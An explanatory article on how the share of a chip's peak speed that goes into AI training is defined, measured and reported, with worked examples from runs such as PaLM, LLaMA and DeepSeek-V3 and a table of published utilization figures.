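# Hardware utilization and achieved FLOP in large-scale AI training runs

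## What separates a chip's peak speed from the computing a training run achieves?

Hardware utilization, in AI training, is the fraction of a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into training the model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the typical range for large distributed runs on its methods page, *Estimation*. Much of the remaining capacity is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. A cluster's theoretical compute can therefore be two or three times what it achieves, and anyone who budgets, schedules or regulates training needs the achieved figure.

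### Operations, chips and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. The computation a training run requires is counted in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. Writers often confuse the two because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* that an exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP) is a fixed amount of computation, not a speed.

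Large training runs use accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. Nearly all of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and accelerators have dedicated circuits for it. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 132 processor blocks on Nvidia's H100 can complete 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle in its matrix circuits, compared with 256 32-bit operations in its general-purpose circuits. Multiplying 132 blocks by 4,096 operations per cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second gives 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, the peak throughput on Nvidia's specification sheet. A program would reach that peak only if every matrix circuit finished useful work on every cycle, which no real program manages.

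The peak also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. On recent chips, going from the 16-bit format BF16 to the 8-bit format FP8 typically doubles the peak. Google's Ironwood TPU goes from 2,307 × 10^12 FLOP/s in BF16 to 4,614 × 10^12 in FP8, and the H100 goes from 989 × 10^12 to 1,978 × 10^12. A utilization percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format. An H100 that sustains 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s is running at 40% of its BF16 peak or 20% of its FP8 peak.

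### One training step

A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model's layers, produce predictions and compute a loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and compute a gradient for each of the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient shows how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Chips that processed different tokens then exchange and combine their gradients, and the training software uses the result to update the weights. In the usual synchronous scheme, the next step cannot start until the exchange is complete, so one slow chip can hold up thousands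 of others.

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would need centuries to train it. Engineers divide the work in five main ways, and usually combine several:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the model and a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices, so that several chips each compute part of the same multiplication.
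- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and passes intermediate results down the line.
- Context parallelism cuts a long sequence of tokens into stretches and gives each chip one stretch.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and spreads those separate blocks of parameters ("experts") over different chips.

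All five save memory or increase speed but require more communication. Expert parallelism, for example, adds two exchanges among the chips at every expert layer, one to send tokens to their experts and one to return the results, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The forward and backward passes contain nearly all the arithmetic in a training step. A weight matrix with P rows and M columns holds PM parameters. For each token, the forward pass multiplies a list of P numbers by this matrix to get M numbers. Each of those M numbers is a sum of P products, which takes P multiplications and about P additions. The whole multiplication therefore takes about 2PM FLOP, or two per parameter.

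The backward pass has to compute two things for the same matrix. One is how the loss changes with each weight, because the update needs it. That takes a product of the layer's inputs with the gradients arriving from the layer above, and costs 2PM FLOP per token. The other is how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, because the layer below cannot compute its own gradients without it. That is another matrix multiplication, and another 2PM FLOP. The backward pass thus costs four operations per parameter and the two passes together cost six:

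training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count should include only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, and so omits more arithmetic as the model processes longer texts. How To Scale Your Model calculates that, in a typical design, these comparisons add a fraction T/8D to the rest of the arithmetic, where T is the text's length in tokens and D is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of about 8,000, the comparisons take as much arithmetic as everything else only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens. The rule is good enough for planning most pretraining, which uses shorter texts.

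### From peak speed to achieved FLOP

The 6-FLOP rule gives the amount of computation that the model needs. The hardware has to supply it, and EleutherAI, an open research group, writes the balance as a single equation: the throughput that the hardware actually delivers, times the training time, equals 6 × parameters × tokens. The difficulty is in the word "actually". Spelled out, the hardware side reads:

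achieved FLOP = number of chips × peak throughput × elapsed time × effective training time × MFU

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. It excludes time spent restarting after a failure and time spent on steps that are lost in a crash because they came after the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state).

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) covers the time when training is progressing. It is the FLOP/s that the model's mathematics requires at the observed training speed, divided by peak throughput. Google researchers introduced it in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a comparison between the tokens per second that a system processes and the number it would process at peak FLOP/s. MaxText's *Performance metrics*, the documentation of an open-source training program, calculates the same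 ratio by dividing the theoretically optimal time for a step by the measured time. At 25% MFU, each step takes four times as long as it would at peak throughput. When the hardware repeats operations to save memory, the repeats do not count, since the model's mathematics requires each operation only once.

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each (about what an H100 offers in BF16) have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, so at full speed they would finish in 600,000 seconds, or 7 days. End-to-end utilization is the model FLOP of the finished run divided by the peak FLOP of all the chip-hours spent on it. At 40% MFU and 90% effective training time, it is 0.40 × 0.90 = 36%, and the run takes 19 days.

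Because MFU and effective training time multiply, the same proportional loss in either one lengthens the run by the same amount. But the two rarely vary over the same range. In the example, the run would take 26 days if MFU fell to 30%, and 22 days if effective training time fell to 80%.

Applying the identity can subtract downtime twice. If an engineer divides all the tokens by all the calendar time, breakdowns included, the resulting "MFU" already reflects the lost hours, and multiplying it by 90% subtracts them again. Older estimates avoid this problem because they don't separate downtime from slow steps. For example, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a summary on the Alignment Forum, multiply training time, number of cores and peak FLOP/s by one "utilization rate". If the training time is the full elapsed time, that rate has to account for both slow steps and downtime.

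### Job, run and fleet

Three different quantities are called utilization, and press reports in particular confuse them. MFU applies to a job while it is running, and effective training time applies to a run from start to finish. The third, the share of a company's chips that are busy, applies to the whole fleet and depends on how well the company keeps its machines supplied with work.

Google's engineers keep the three apart with a formula of their own. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, express the efficiency of Google's TPU fleet as a product of three ratios:

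- Scheduling goodput is the chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once, divided by the fleet's total chip-time.
- Runtime goodput is the part of that allocated time which produces progress saved in a checkpoint.
- Program goodput is the ideal execution time at peak speed, divided by the actual execution time.

Runtime goodput corresponds closely to effective training time. Program goodput is similar to MFU, but Google computes it from the program's graph of operations instead of a formula for the model. Wongpanich and colleagues report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. A fleet with 95% scheduling goodput that ran only jobs like the one in the example would turn 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 34%, of its theoretical peak capacity into training. About two-thirds of that capacity would go unused even though almost every chip was occupied.

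The word "goodput" can also be misread on its own. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93% for the training of Gemini 2.5, Google's 2025 model, across several data centers. Like the 90% in the example, this is a share of time, and it doesn't measure how fast the chips worked during that time.

A low MFU can be mistaken for a sign that most chips are idle. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* described an internal memo from Elon Musk's xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of about 11%. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but conceded that most competitors struggled to pass 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* presented the figure as the share of chips in use, which would mean about 490,000 GPUs were idle. But every GPU could be busy at an MFU of 11%. The memo's average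 may still have included some idle chips, since The Information blamed low utilization partly on lulls between experiments while researchers study their results. Without knowing how the memo defined MFU, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the shortfall came from slow jobs and how much from idle chips.

Nvidia has had a milder version of the same problem. When its engineers reviewed a group of large internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that Pedersen and colleagues give as the healthy range. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported MFU, so Nvidia could not tell from these reports how most of its GPU-hours were used.

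### Money, time and law

Owners and cloud customers pay for chip-hours regardless of how much computing the chips do. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost $3.3 million at full speed (1.7 million chip-hours), but it costs $9.3 million at the realistic speed (4.6 million chip-hours). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same logic to estimate costs. They divide a model's training FLOP by peak throughput times MFU, convert the result to hours and multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. For pretraining by two Chinese developers, they assume an MFU between 15% and 35%. The estimated cost varies by a factor of 2.3 across that range, compared with a factor of 2 across the range of rental prices.

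Because utilization varies, a run's share of spending can also differ from its share of FLOP. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with more failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

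A training run that falls short of peak speed needs more days or more chips. At 36% end-to-end utilization, finishing the example run in the original 7 days would take about 28,000 chips instead of 10,000, assuming utilization does not drop as the cluster grows.

Legal thresholds in FLOP refer to the computation performed, which can't be read directly from a chip count or a budget. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The example cluster would cross that threshold after 12 days at peak speed, but after 32 days at 36% of peak. Using peak speed instead of achieved speed would therefore overstate the computation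 2.8-fold, while the Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%.

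## How is utilization measured, and why can two figures for the same run differ?

Two correct measurements of the same training run can give very different utilization figures. In 2022, Google published two figures for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that it trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, announced a "hardware FLOPs utilization" of 57.8%. The PaLM paper also gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 46.2%. Both figures use the same chips, peak throughput and training speed, and differ only in which operations they count. This is one of several choices that affect any utilization figure.

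### The PaLM formula

Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*, reproduce the PaLM paper's formula for MFU:

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) / P

P is the combined peak of all the chips. N is the number of parameters, and the 6N term comes from the 6-FLOP rule. The second term adds the computation for attention. L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads per layer (parallel copies of the mechanism that compares tokens), Q is how many numbers each head uses to represent a token, and T is the sequence length in tokens.

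The 12 comes from the same kind of counting as the 6. For each token, a head compares a list of Q numbers with a similar list for each of the T tokens in the sequence, which takes about 2QT operations. It then adds up T more lists, weighted by the results, which takes another 2QT. Across all H heads and L layers, the forward pass takes 4LHQT operations per token. The backward pass takes twice as many, for a total of 12LHQT.

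For example, Meta reported that its 2023 model LLaMA trained at about 380 tokens per second on each A100 GPU. With 65 billion parameters, 6N is 390 billion FLOP per token. The model has 80 layers and a width (H × Q) of 8,192, and Meta trained it on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so attention adds 16 billion FLOP per token. At 380 tokens per second, the total of 406 billion FLOP per token gives 154 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. The A100's BF16 peak is 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the MFU is 49.5%, which matches the value Hagemann and colleagues obtain.

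### MFU and HFU

PaLM's higher figure, 57.8%, is its hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which counts every operation the chips execute. HFU differs from MFU mostly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but a large model produces more of them than the chips can store, so training programs often discard some and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter, making eight instead of six, so HFU can be up to a third higher than MFU. PaLM's HFU was 25% higher than its MFU, so its chips executed about a quarter more arithmetic than the model required.

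HFU can go up when training slows down. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) timed a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100s at Nvidia. With full recomputation, a training step took 49.05 seconds. They then recomputed only the part of the attention calculation whose results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to repeat, and spread the stored results more evenly over the chips. This cut the step to 37.83 seconds, at an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%. The step times imply an MFU of about 43% for the slower version. But its chips executed about a third more arithmetic than the model needed, so its HFU was about 58%, slightly higher than the faster version's.

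HFU depends on how engineers wrote the program, so unlike MFU, it has no fixed relation to training speed. According to MaxText, operation counts from Google's compiler can include bookkeeping, such as rearranging data for the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and may be wrong for hand-written chip routines.

According to NVIDIA, most reports before PaLM used HFU, so older figures need converting before they can be compared with MFU. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* converts a set of NVIDIA benchmarks by multiplying them by 0.75, the ratio of six operations to eight, so a published 52% becomes 39%. This method works only if the program repeated the whole forward pass. The faster program of Korthikanti and colleagues had an HFU of 57% and an MFU of 56%, but multiplying its HFU by 0.75 would give an MFU of 43%.

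### Which operations count

Two MFU figures for the same run can differ because people count different operations, mainly in attention. In a language model that predicts the next token, each token draws only on earlier ones, so about half of the comparisons counted in the PaLM formula are unnecessary. MaxText used to count them all, as PaLM does, but now counts half. Others use the 6-FLOP rule and leave attention out. For LLaMA, MFU is 49.5% when all the comparisons are counted, 48.5% when half are, and 47.5% when attention is left out.

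That is a small spread, but it grows with the length of the text. By MaxText's estimate, attention accounts for around 10% of all FLOP for sequences of 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% at 128,000, depending on the model's dimensions. If attention makes up 90% of a full count, counting only half of it lowers an MFU of 40% to 22% without any change in the training speed. The full count also inflates the MFU of a program that skips the unnecessary half, because it includes arithmetic that the chips never did. With long enough texts and an efficient enough program, MFU under the full count could in principle exceed 100%. Some models also restrict attention to a window of nearby tokens, and a formula that ignores the window overstates the work even more.

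Embeddings make a smaller difference. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, which requires no multiplication. At the other end, an output layer of the same size computes a score for every vocabulary entry by matrix multiplication. Some models use a single table for both jobs, and then multiplying all parameters by six gives the right count. If the tables are separate, this method overstates the count because it treats the lookup as arithmetic. In a 13-billion-parameter model with a width of 5,120, a table for 128,000 tokens holds 0.66 billion parameters, so the count is about 5% too high. Hagemann and colleagues, whose models have a vocabulary of that size, warn that the large vocabulary can make their MFU look better than that of models with smaller ones.

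Korthikanti and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the operations in each matrix multiplication. In their formula, attention increases the arithmetic of the layers' weight matrices by a fraction s/(6h), and the output layer increases it by v/(12hL), where s is the sequence length, h the width, v the vocabulary size and L the number of layers. These terms are 5.6% and 1.4% for their 22-billion-parameter model, but 1.3% and 0.1% for their trillion-parameter model, so the 6-FLOP rule becomes more accurate as models grow, provided the sequences stay short.

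For mixture-of-experts models, the count should use the active parameters, but developers don't always publish that number. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI training and serving systems, uses the active count where it can and otherwise uses the total, which can inflate the result many times over.

A count can also be too low because it omits part of the model. LMMs-Engine's *Model FLOPs Utilization (MFU) Reference*, the documentation for software that trains models to handle text, images and video, reports an MFU of 25–30% for the Bagel model on 32 H100s. The calculation leaves out the component that encodes images, although the documentation calls that component's share of the work non-negligible, so the actual utilization was higher than the reported figure.

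MFU and HFU usually count only matrix multiplications, because other operations contribute very little arithmetic, though they can still take a lot of time. NVIDIA cites measurements of BERT, a language model from 2018, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time.

### Which peak to divide by

Nvidia's data sheets list two peaks for the same chip and number format. The higher one, marked "with sparsity", applies when a matrix contains zeros in a fixed pattern that the circuits can skip. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so the lower peak is the right one. CoreWeave's *measuring mfu and job performance*, a guide from a cloud company that rents out GPUs, warns customers against using the sparse figure, which is exactly double the dense one and so halves the reported MFU.

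People disagree more about which number format's peak to use. CoreWeave tells its customers to use the peak for the format they train in. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always divides by the BF16 peak. The two rules give the same figure for a BF16 run, but for an FP8 run, dividing by the BF16 peak gives a figure twice as high.

Many recent runs mix formats, so neither peak is quite right. Pedersen and colleagues propose an effective peak for these runs. They calculate how long the chip would take to do the operations in each format at full speed, add up the times, and divide the total number of operations by the total time. An H100 that does 80% of its operations in FP8 and 20% in BF16 has an effective peak of about 1,650 × 10^12 FLOP/s, compared with 989 × 10^12 for BF16 alone and 1,978 × 10^12 for FP8 alone.

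MFU can then change while the training speed stays the same. Pedersen and colleagues followed a run on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs that normally mixed BF16, FP8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4. Its engineers sometimes switched to BF16 alone to track down problems. Each GPU still delivered roughly the same FLOP/s, but MFU rose because the effective peak was lower.

A chip's power limit also matters. *TPU v4* (2023), a paper by Google engineers, points out that the A100's rated peak assumes a clock speed of 1,410 MHz. When the engineers ran BERT on A100s, the clock averaged 1,280 MHz because Nvidia's software was capping the power. A run at 40% of the rated peak would be at 44% of the peak for that slower clock. MFU normally uses the rated peak, even though no chip reaches it in practice. Manufacturers also sell versions of a chip with different power limits and rated peaks under one name, so "H100"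 alone isn't enough to determine which peak to use in the calculation.

### DeepSeek-V3, at 35% or 17%

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test of these conventions, since DeepSeek used FP8 for much of the training and published the numbers that an outsider needs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, 14.8 trillion tokens, and 2.664 million hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 GPUs. The calculation is short:

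- The model required 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The GPUs worked for 2.664 million × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
- Each GPU therefore averaged 343 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to meet US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has slower links between neighboring GPUs and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Neither change affects the BF16 and FP8 peaks, so the H100's figures apply. DeepSeek's GPUs ran at 34.6% of the BF16 peak, or 17.3% of the FP8 peak.

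The 6-FLOP rule is itself only an approximation here. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the training cost at about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion by the rule. That makes four defensible answers for one run:

| FLOP per token | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (6-FLOP rule) | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| 250 billion (Zhao and colleagues) | 39.0% | 19.5% |

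For Qwen-72B, a dense model from Alibaba, Zhao and colleagues give 394 billion FLOP per token, less than the 432 billion given by the rule, so DeepSeek's way of counting isn't simply the rule plus an allowance for attention.

The BF16 peak is the better denominator for comparing DeepSeek's training speed with that of a BF16 run on similar chips, as long as it is used for both. A peak close to the FP8 one is better for measuring how much of the hardware's capacity went unused. The FP8 peak itself is slightly too high because DeepSeek kept some operations in higher precision. If nine-tenths of the arithmetic was in FP8, utilization against the effective peak would be 19% by the 6-FLOP rule.

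Some answers are wrong. Counting all 671 billion parameters, instead of only those used for each token, would give more than 600% of the BF16 peak, which is obviously an error. The same mistake would be easy to miss in a model that uses half its parameters for each token, where it would turn 20% into 40%. Using DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would give 33%, which is too low because that total includes two later stages of training whose tokens are not among the 14.8 trillion.

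### Which steps and which hours

It isn't clear whether DeepSeek's GPU-hours include downtime. The technical report also gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek may therefore have multiplied a steady rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. In that case the 35% is an MFU, and restarts would lower the end-to-end figure. If the hours come from a log, the 35% already reflects any time the run lost.

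Most published figures cover a much shorter time. Hagemann and colleagues ran ten steps for each configuration they tested, dropped the first as a warm-up, and averaged the other nine. Their best result, 70.5% for a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s, was the highest in a large search over such tests. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but it doesn't show what a run would average over two months. Google's TPU v4 benchmarks also used synthetic text and stopped before the models had finished learning.

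A benchmark may also use far fewer chips than a real run. Korthikanti and colleagues measured their 56.0% on 280 GPUs. When they ran eight copies of the model on 2,240 GPUs, and the copies had to exchange gradients, MFU fell to 54.2%.

The MFU reported for a long run also depends on how it is averaged. If 900 of 1,000 steps take about 10 seconds, and the other 100 take about 20 because of a slow worker or a checkpoint, a typical step might have an MFU of 40%. The median would then be 40%, but the average over total time would be about 36%. A developer who reports only the best stretch of steps can get a figure above 40%.

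The narrowest window excludes waiting within a step. For runs on TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the model's FLOP by only the time when operations that perform those FLOP are running. MaxText divides by the full step time, including time when no such operation is running, so its figure for the same run can be lower.

### Reading utilization from the chips

All these methods rely on somebody's formula for the model's FLOP, and formulas go out of date as models change. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, tried to do without one. Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters that operators can read without altering the training program. Two of them are enough for an estimate:

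utilization ≈ share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are active × (current clock speed / maximum clock speed)

If the matrix circuits are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the estimate is 40%. The number format doesn't affect the method, because an active cycle counts the same in BF16 as in FP8.

Pedersen and colleagues first checked the estimate on single matrix multiplications, where the exact amount of arithmetic is known. They ran 500 of random sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and format. The counters typically read one or two percentage points too high because the software cuts matrices into tiles of fixed size and pads incomplete tiles with zeros, which the circuits multiply like any other numbers. After correcting for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every combination were within two points of the true value.

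They then compared the counters with the MFU that training programs reported for 608 jobs on H100s at a commercial cluster in August and September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and each ran on between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. The correlation across all 608 jobs was 0.53. The paper's abstract gives 0.78 for the same 608 jobs, but that figure excludes 82 of them.

Nvidia's engineers had a reason for removing the 82. They looked into the jobs where the two measures disagreed most and found two errors in the way the training program Megatron-LM counted FLOP:

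- One group of jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model that shrinks each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The formula assumed that the experts worked on all 2,048. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54.27% while the counters showed 25.58%. With the right formula, its MFU was 18.45%.
- Another group trained models that combine several kinds of layer, including Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. The formula treated every layer as attention followed by a dense block. It gave 24.51%, and the counters 15.56%. After a correction, later runs of a similar model reported about 18%, within a point of the counters.

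These are real mistakes, and the first made a mediocre job look like one of the best in the fleet. But agreement was bound to improve once the researchers excluded cases of large disagreement. Even then, one in six of the remaining jobs showed a gap of more than ten percentage points. In the 288-GPU job, the counters were still seven points above the corrected MFU. The method did better in the run on 6,144 GB200s, where the averages for 174 jobs correlated at 0.98 with reported MFU.

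The third discrepancy that Pedersen and colleagues describe arose because the formula left out recomputation. For a run on 256 GB200s, training a model that generates realistic video, the reported MFU was 26% while the counters showed 34%. Including recomputation raised the reported figure to 33% without making the training any faster, and the engineers treated the change as correcting an error. By the PaLM definition, though, 26% was the right MFU, and 33% is an HFU.

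Nvidia now promotes the method under the name Tensor Flop Utilization. In a December 4, 2026 post, it describes the measure as a proxy for MFU that operators can collect across a whole fleet, including from jobs for which nobody has written a FLOP formula. According to an AI-generated summary on the same page, general language-model training averaged 17.2% by this measure in a survey covering 54.8 million GPU-hours, and the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%.

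The counter reading is more accurately called a proxy for HFU, because the counters register all the work that the matrix circuits execute, whether or not the training needs it. Padding, recomputation and steps that a run later loses in a crash all raise the reading. The counters miss arithmetic outside the matrix circuits, though there is little of it. The reading can also fall when training gets faster. If a team switches from BF16 to FP8 and trains 30% faster, utilization falls because the chips' peak speed is twice as high in FP8.

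Counters are better at catching waste that leaves the matrix circuits idle. One of Nvidia's robotics teams got a suspiciously low reading while training a model on 256 H100s. The reading didn't show the cause, so the team recorded a detailed trace of the program. Somebody had left a debugging option on, and the processors were checking every exchange of data between GPUs while the matrix circuits sat idle. After the team turned the option off, utilization rose 2.5-fold.

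### What a utilization figure has to state

Anyone who publishes a utilization figure can make it comparable with others by stating:

- the FLOP per token, and how they counted attention, embeddings, experts and recomputation, with the sequence length
- the exact version of the chip and the peak in FLOP/s that they divided by, with the number format
- the steps or hours that the figure covers, and whether these include warm-up, checkpoints and downtime
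- the number of chips, and whether the figure comes from a full training run or a short benchmark.

Differences in model design also make utilization figures harder to compare. Google marks PaLM's MFU as not directly comparable with the others in its table because PaLM computes each layer's attention and feedforward blocks in parallel, which is faster than the standard arrangement. Training speed in tokens per second per chip is the most useful figure to publish alongside the utilization percentage. Others can combine it with the model's dimensions to recalculate utilization by whichever convention they prefer, as Hagemann and colleagues did for LLaMA.

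## What utilization have large training runs reported?

Published utilization figures for large pretraining runs range from about 17% to 55% of peak throughput. The chip alone can't explain the spread, since one run on Nvidia's A100 generation averaged 21% and another set the record of 55%.

### Early runs, 2020 to 2024

Most of the early figures are Google's calculations. The 2022 PaLM paper introduced MFU and also calculated it for three older models, using details their developers had published. The results were 21.3% for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on Nvidia V100 chips, 30.2% for Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, and 32.5% for DeepMind's Gopher. PaLM itself reached 46.2%.

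Utilization figures kept rising for another two years. Hagemann and colleagues calculated about 49% for Meta's LLaMA. In 2024, ByteDance reported 55.2% for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12,288 GPUs with its own training system, MegaScale. Meta reported lower figures for Llama 3 405B that year, with 43% on 8,192 H100s and 38–41% on 16,384. The 38% is for a training stage with much longer texts.

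### Runs from 2025 and 2026

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small run in unusual detail. The model, built by the Italian IT company Engineering Group, is a mixture-of-experts with 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. Pretraining took 23 days and about 235,000 GPU-hours on up to 512 A100s. MFU averaged around 21% and reached 31% in the most efficient stretches, so reporting only the peak would have overstated average utilization by almost 50%.

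Even the 21% may be slightly too high. By the 6-FLOP rule, training 3 billion active parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens requires 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 17% of what the chips could have done in 235,000 GPU-hours. The gap could come from rounding in the parameter count and from attention arithmetic, which the rule leaves out. Alternatively, the GPU-hours may include downtime that the average MFU excludes.

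Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, mostly in BF16. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady running and 18% for all the steps that the chips executed. The second figure is lower because training took a while to get back to full speed after each restart. Neither figure covers time when no steps were running. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 13% of the cluster's peak over the 21.9 days of pretraining. (Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Without them, the figure is 14%.)

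Nvidia has tested the same type of GPU with a much larger model. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12,288 GB300s each delivered 1,060 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) on an internal mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active. The test used MXFP8, an 8-bit format that is the paper's default for speed tests. Reflection puts the BF16 peak of its GPUs at 2,250 TFLOP/s, and the FP8 peak is twice as high, so Nvidia's test ran at 24% of the FP8 peak or 47% of the BF16 peak. Nvidia's specification for a full rack of GB300s implies a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU, which would lower these figures to 21% and 42%.

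Meta also reported throughput without a utilization percentage when it announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It was getting 390 TFLOP/s per GPU while pretraining the largest model, Behemoth, in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs. If the GPUs were H100s, which Meta used for the smaller Llama 4 models, this was 20% of their FP8 peak or 39% of their BF16 peak.

In China, Huawei has reported utilization for two models it trained on its own Ascend chips in 2025. Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, reached more than 50% on 8,192 chips. Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) report 35% in *BaGuaLu-2* for a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 12,288 GPUs. They don't name the manufacturer, but they give a BF16 peak of 480 TFLOP/s per GPU. Their total speed of 2.012 × 10^18 FLOP/s is 34% of the combined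 peak.

| Model (developer) | Date | Chips | Type | Number format | Utilization | Reported or derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | 2020 | V100, count unknown | Dense | 16-bit | 21.3% | Derived by Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (Microsoft, Nvidia) | 2021 | 2,240 A100 | Dense | 16-bit | 30.2% | Derived by Google |
| Gopher 280B (DeepMind) | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | Dense | 16-bit | 32.5% | Derived by Google |
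| PaLM 540B (Google) | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | Dense | 16-bit | 46.2% | Reported |
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | Dense | 16-bit | about 49% | Derived by Hagemann and colleagues |
| MegaScale 175B (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,288 of the A100 generation | Dense | 16-bit | 55.2% | Reported |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 8,192–16,384 H100 | Dense | BF16 | 38–43% | Reported |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | Mixture-of-experts | Mostly FP8 | 35% of BF16 peak, 17% of FP8 peak | Derived from tokens and GPU-hours |
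| Pangu Ultra 135B (Huawei) | 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | Dense | 16-bit | over 50% | Reported |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | about 32,000, probably H100 | Mixture-of-experts | FP8 | 39% of BF16 peak, 20% of FP8 peak | Derived from reported speed |
| Pangu Ultra MoE 718B (Huawei) | 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend | Mixture-of-experts | 16-bit | 30.0% | Reported |
| EngGPT2 16B (Engineering Group) | 2026 | up to 512 A100 | Mixture-of-experts | 16-bit | 21% average, 31% peak | Reported |
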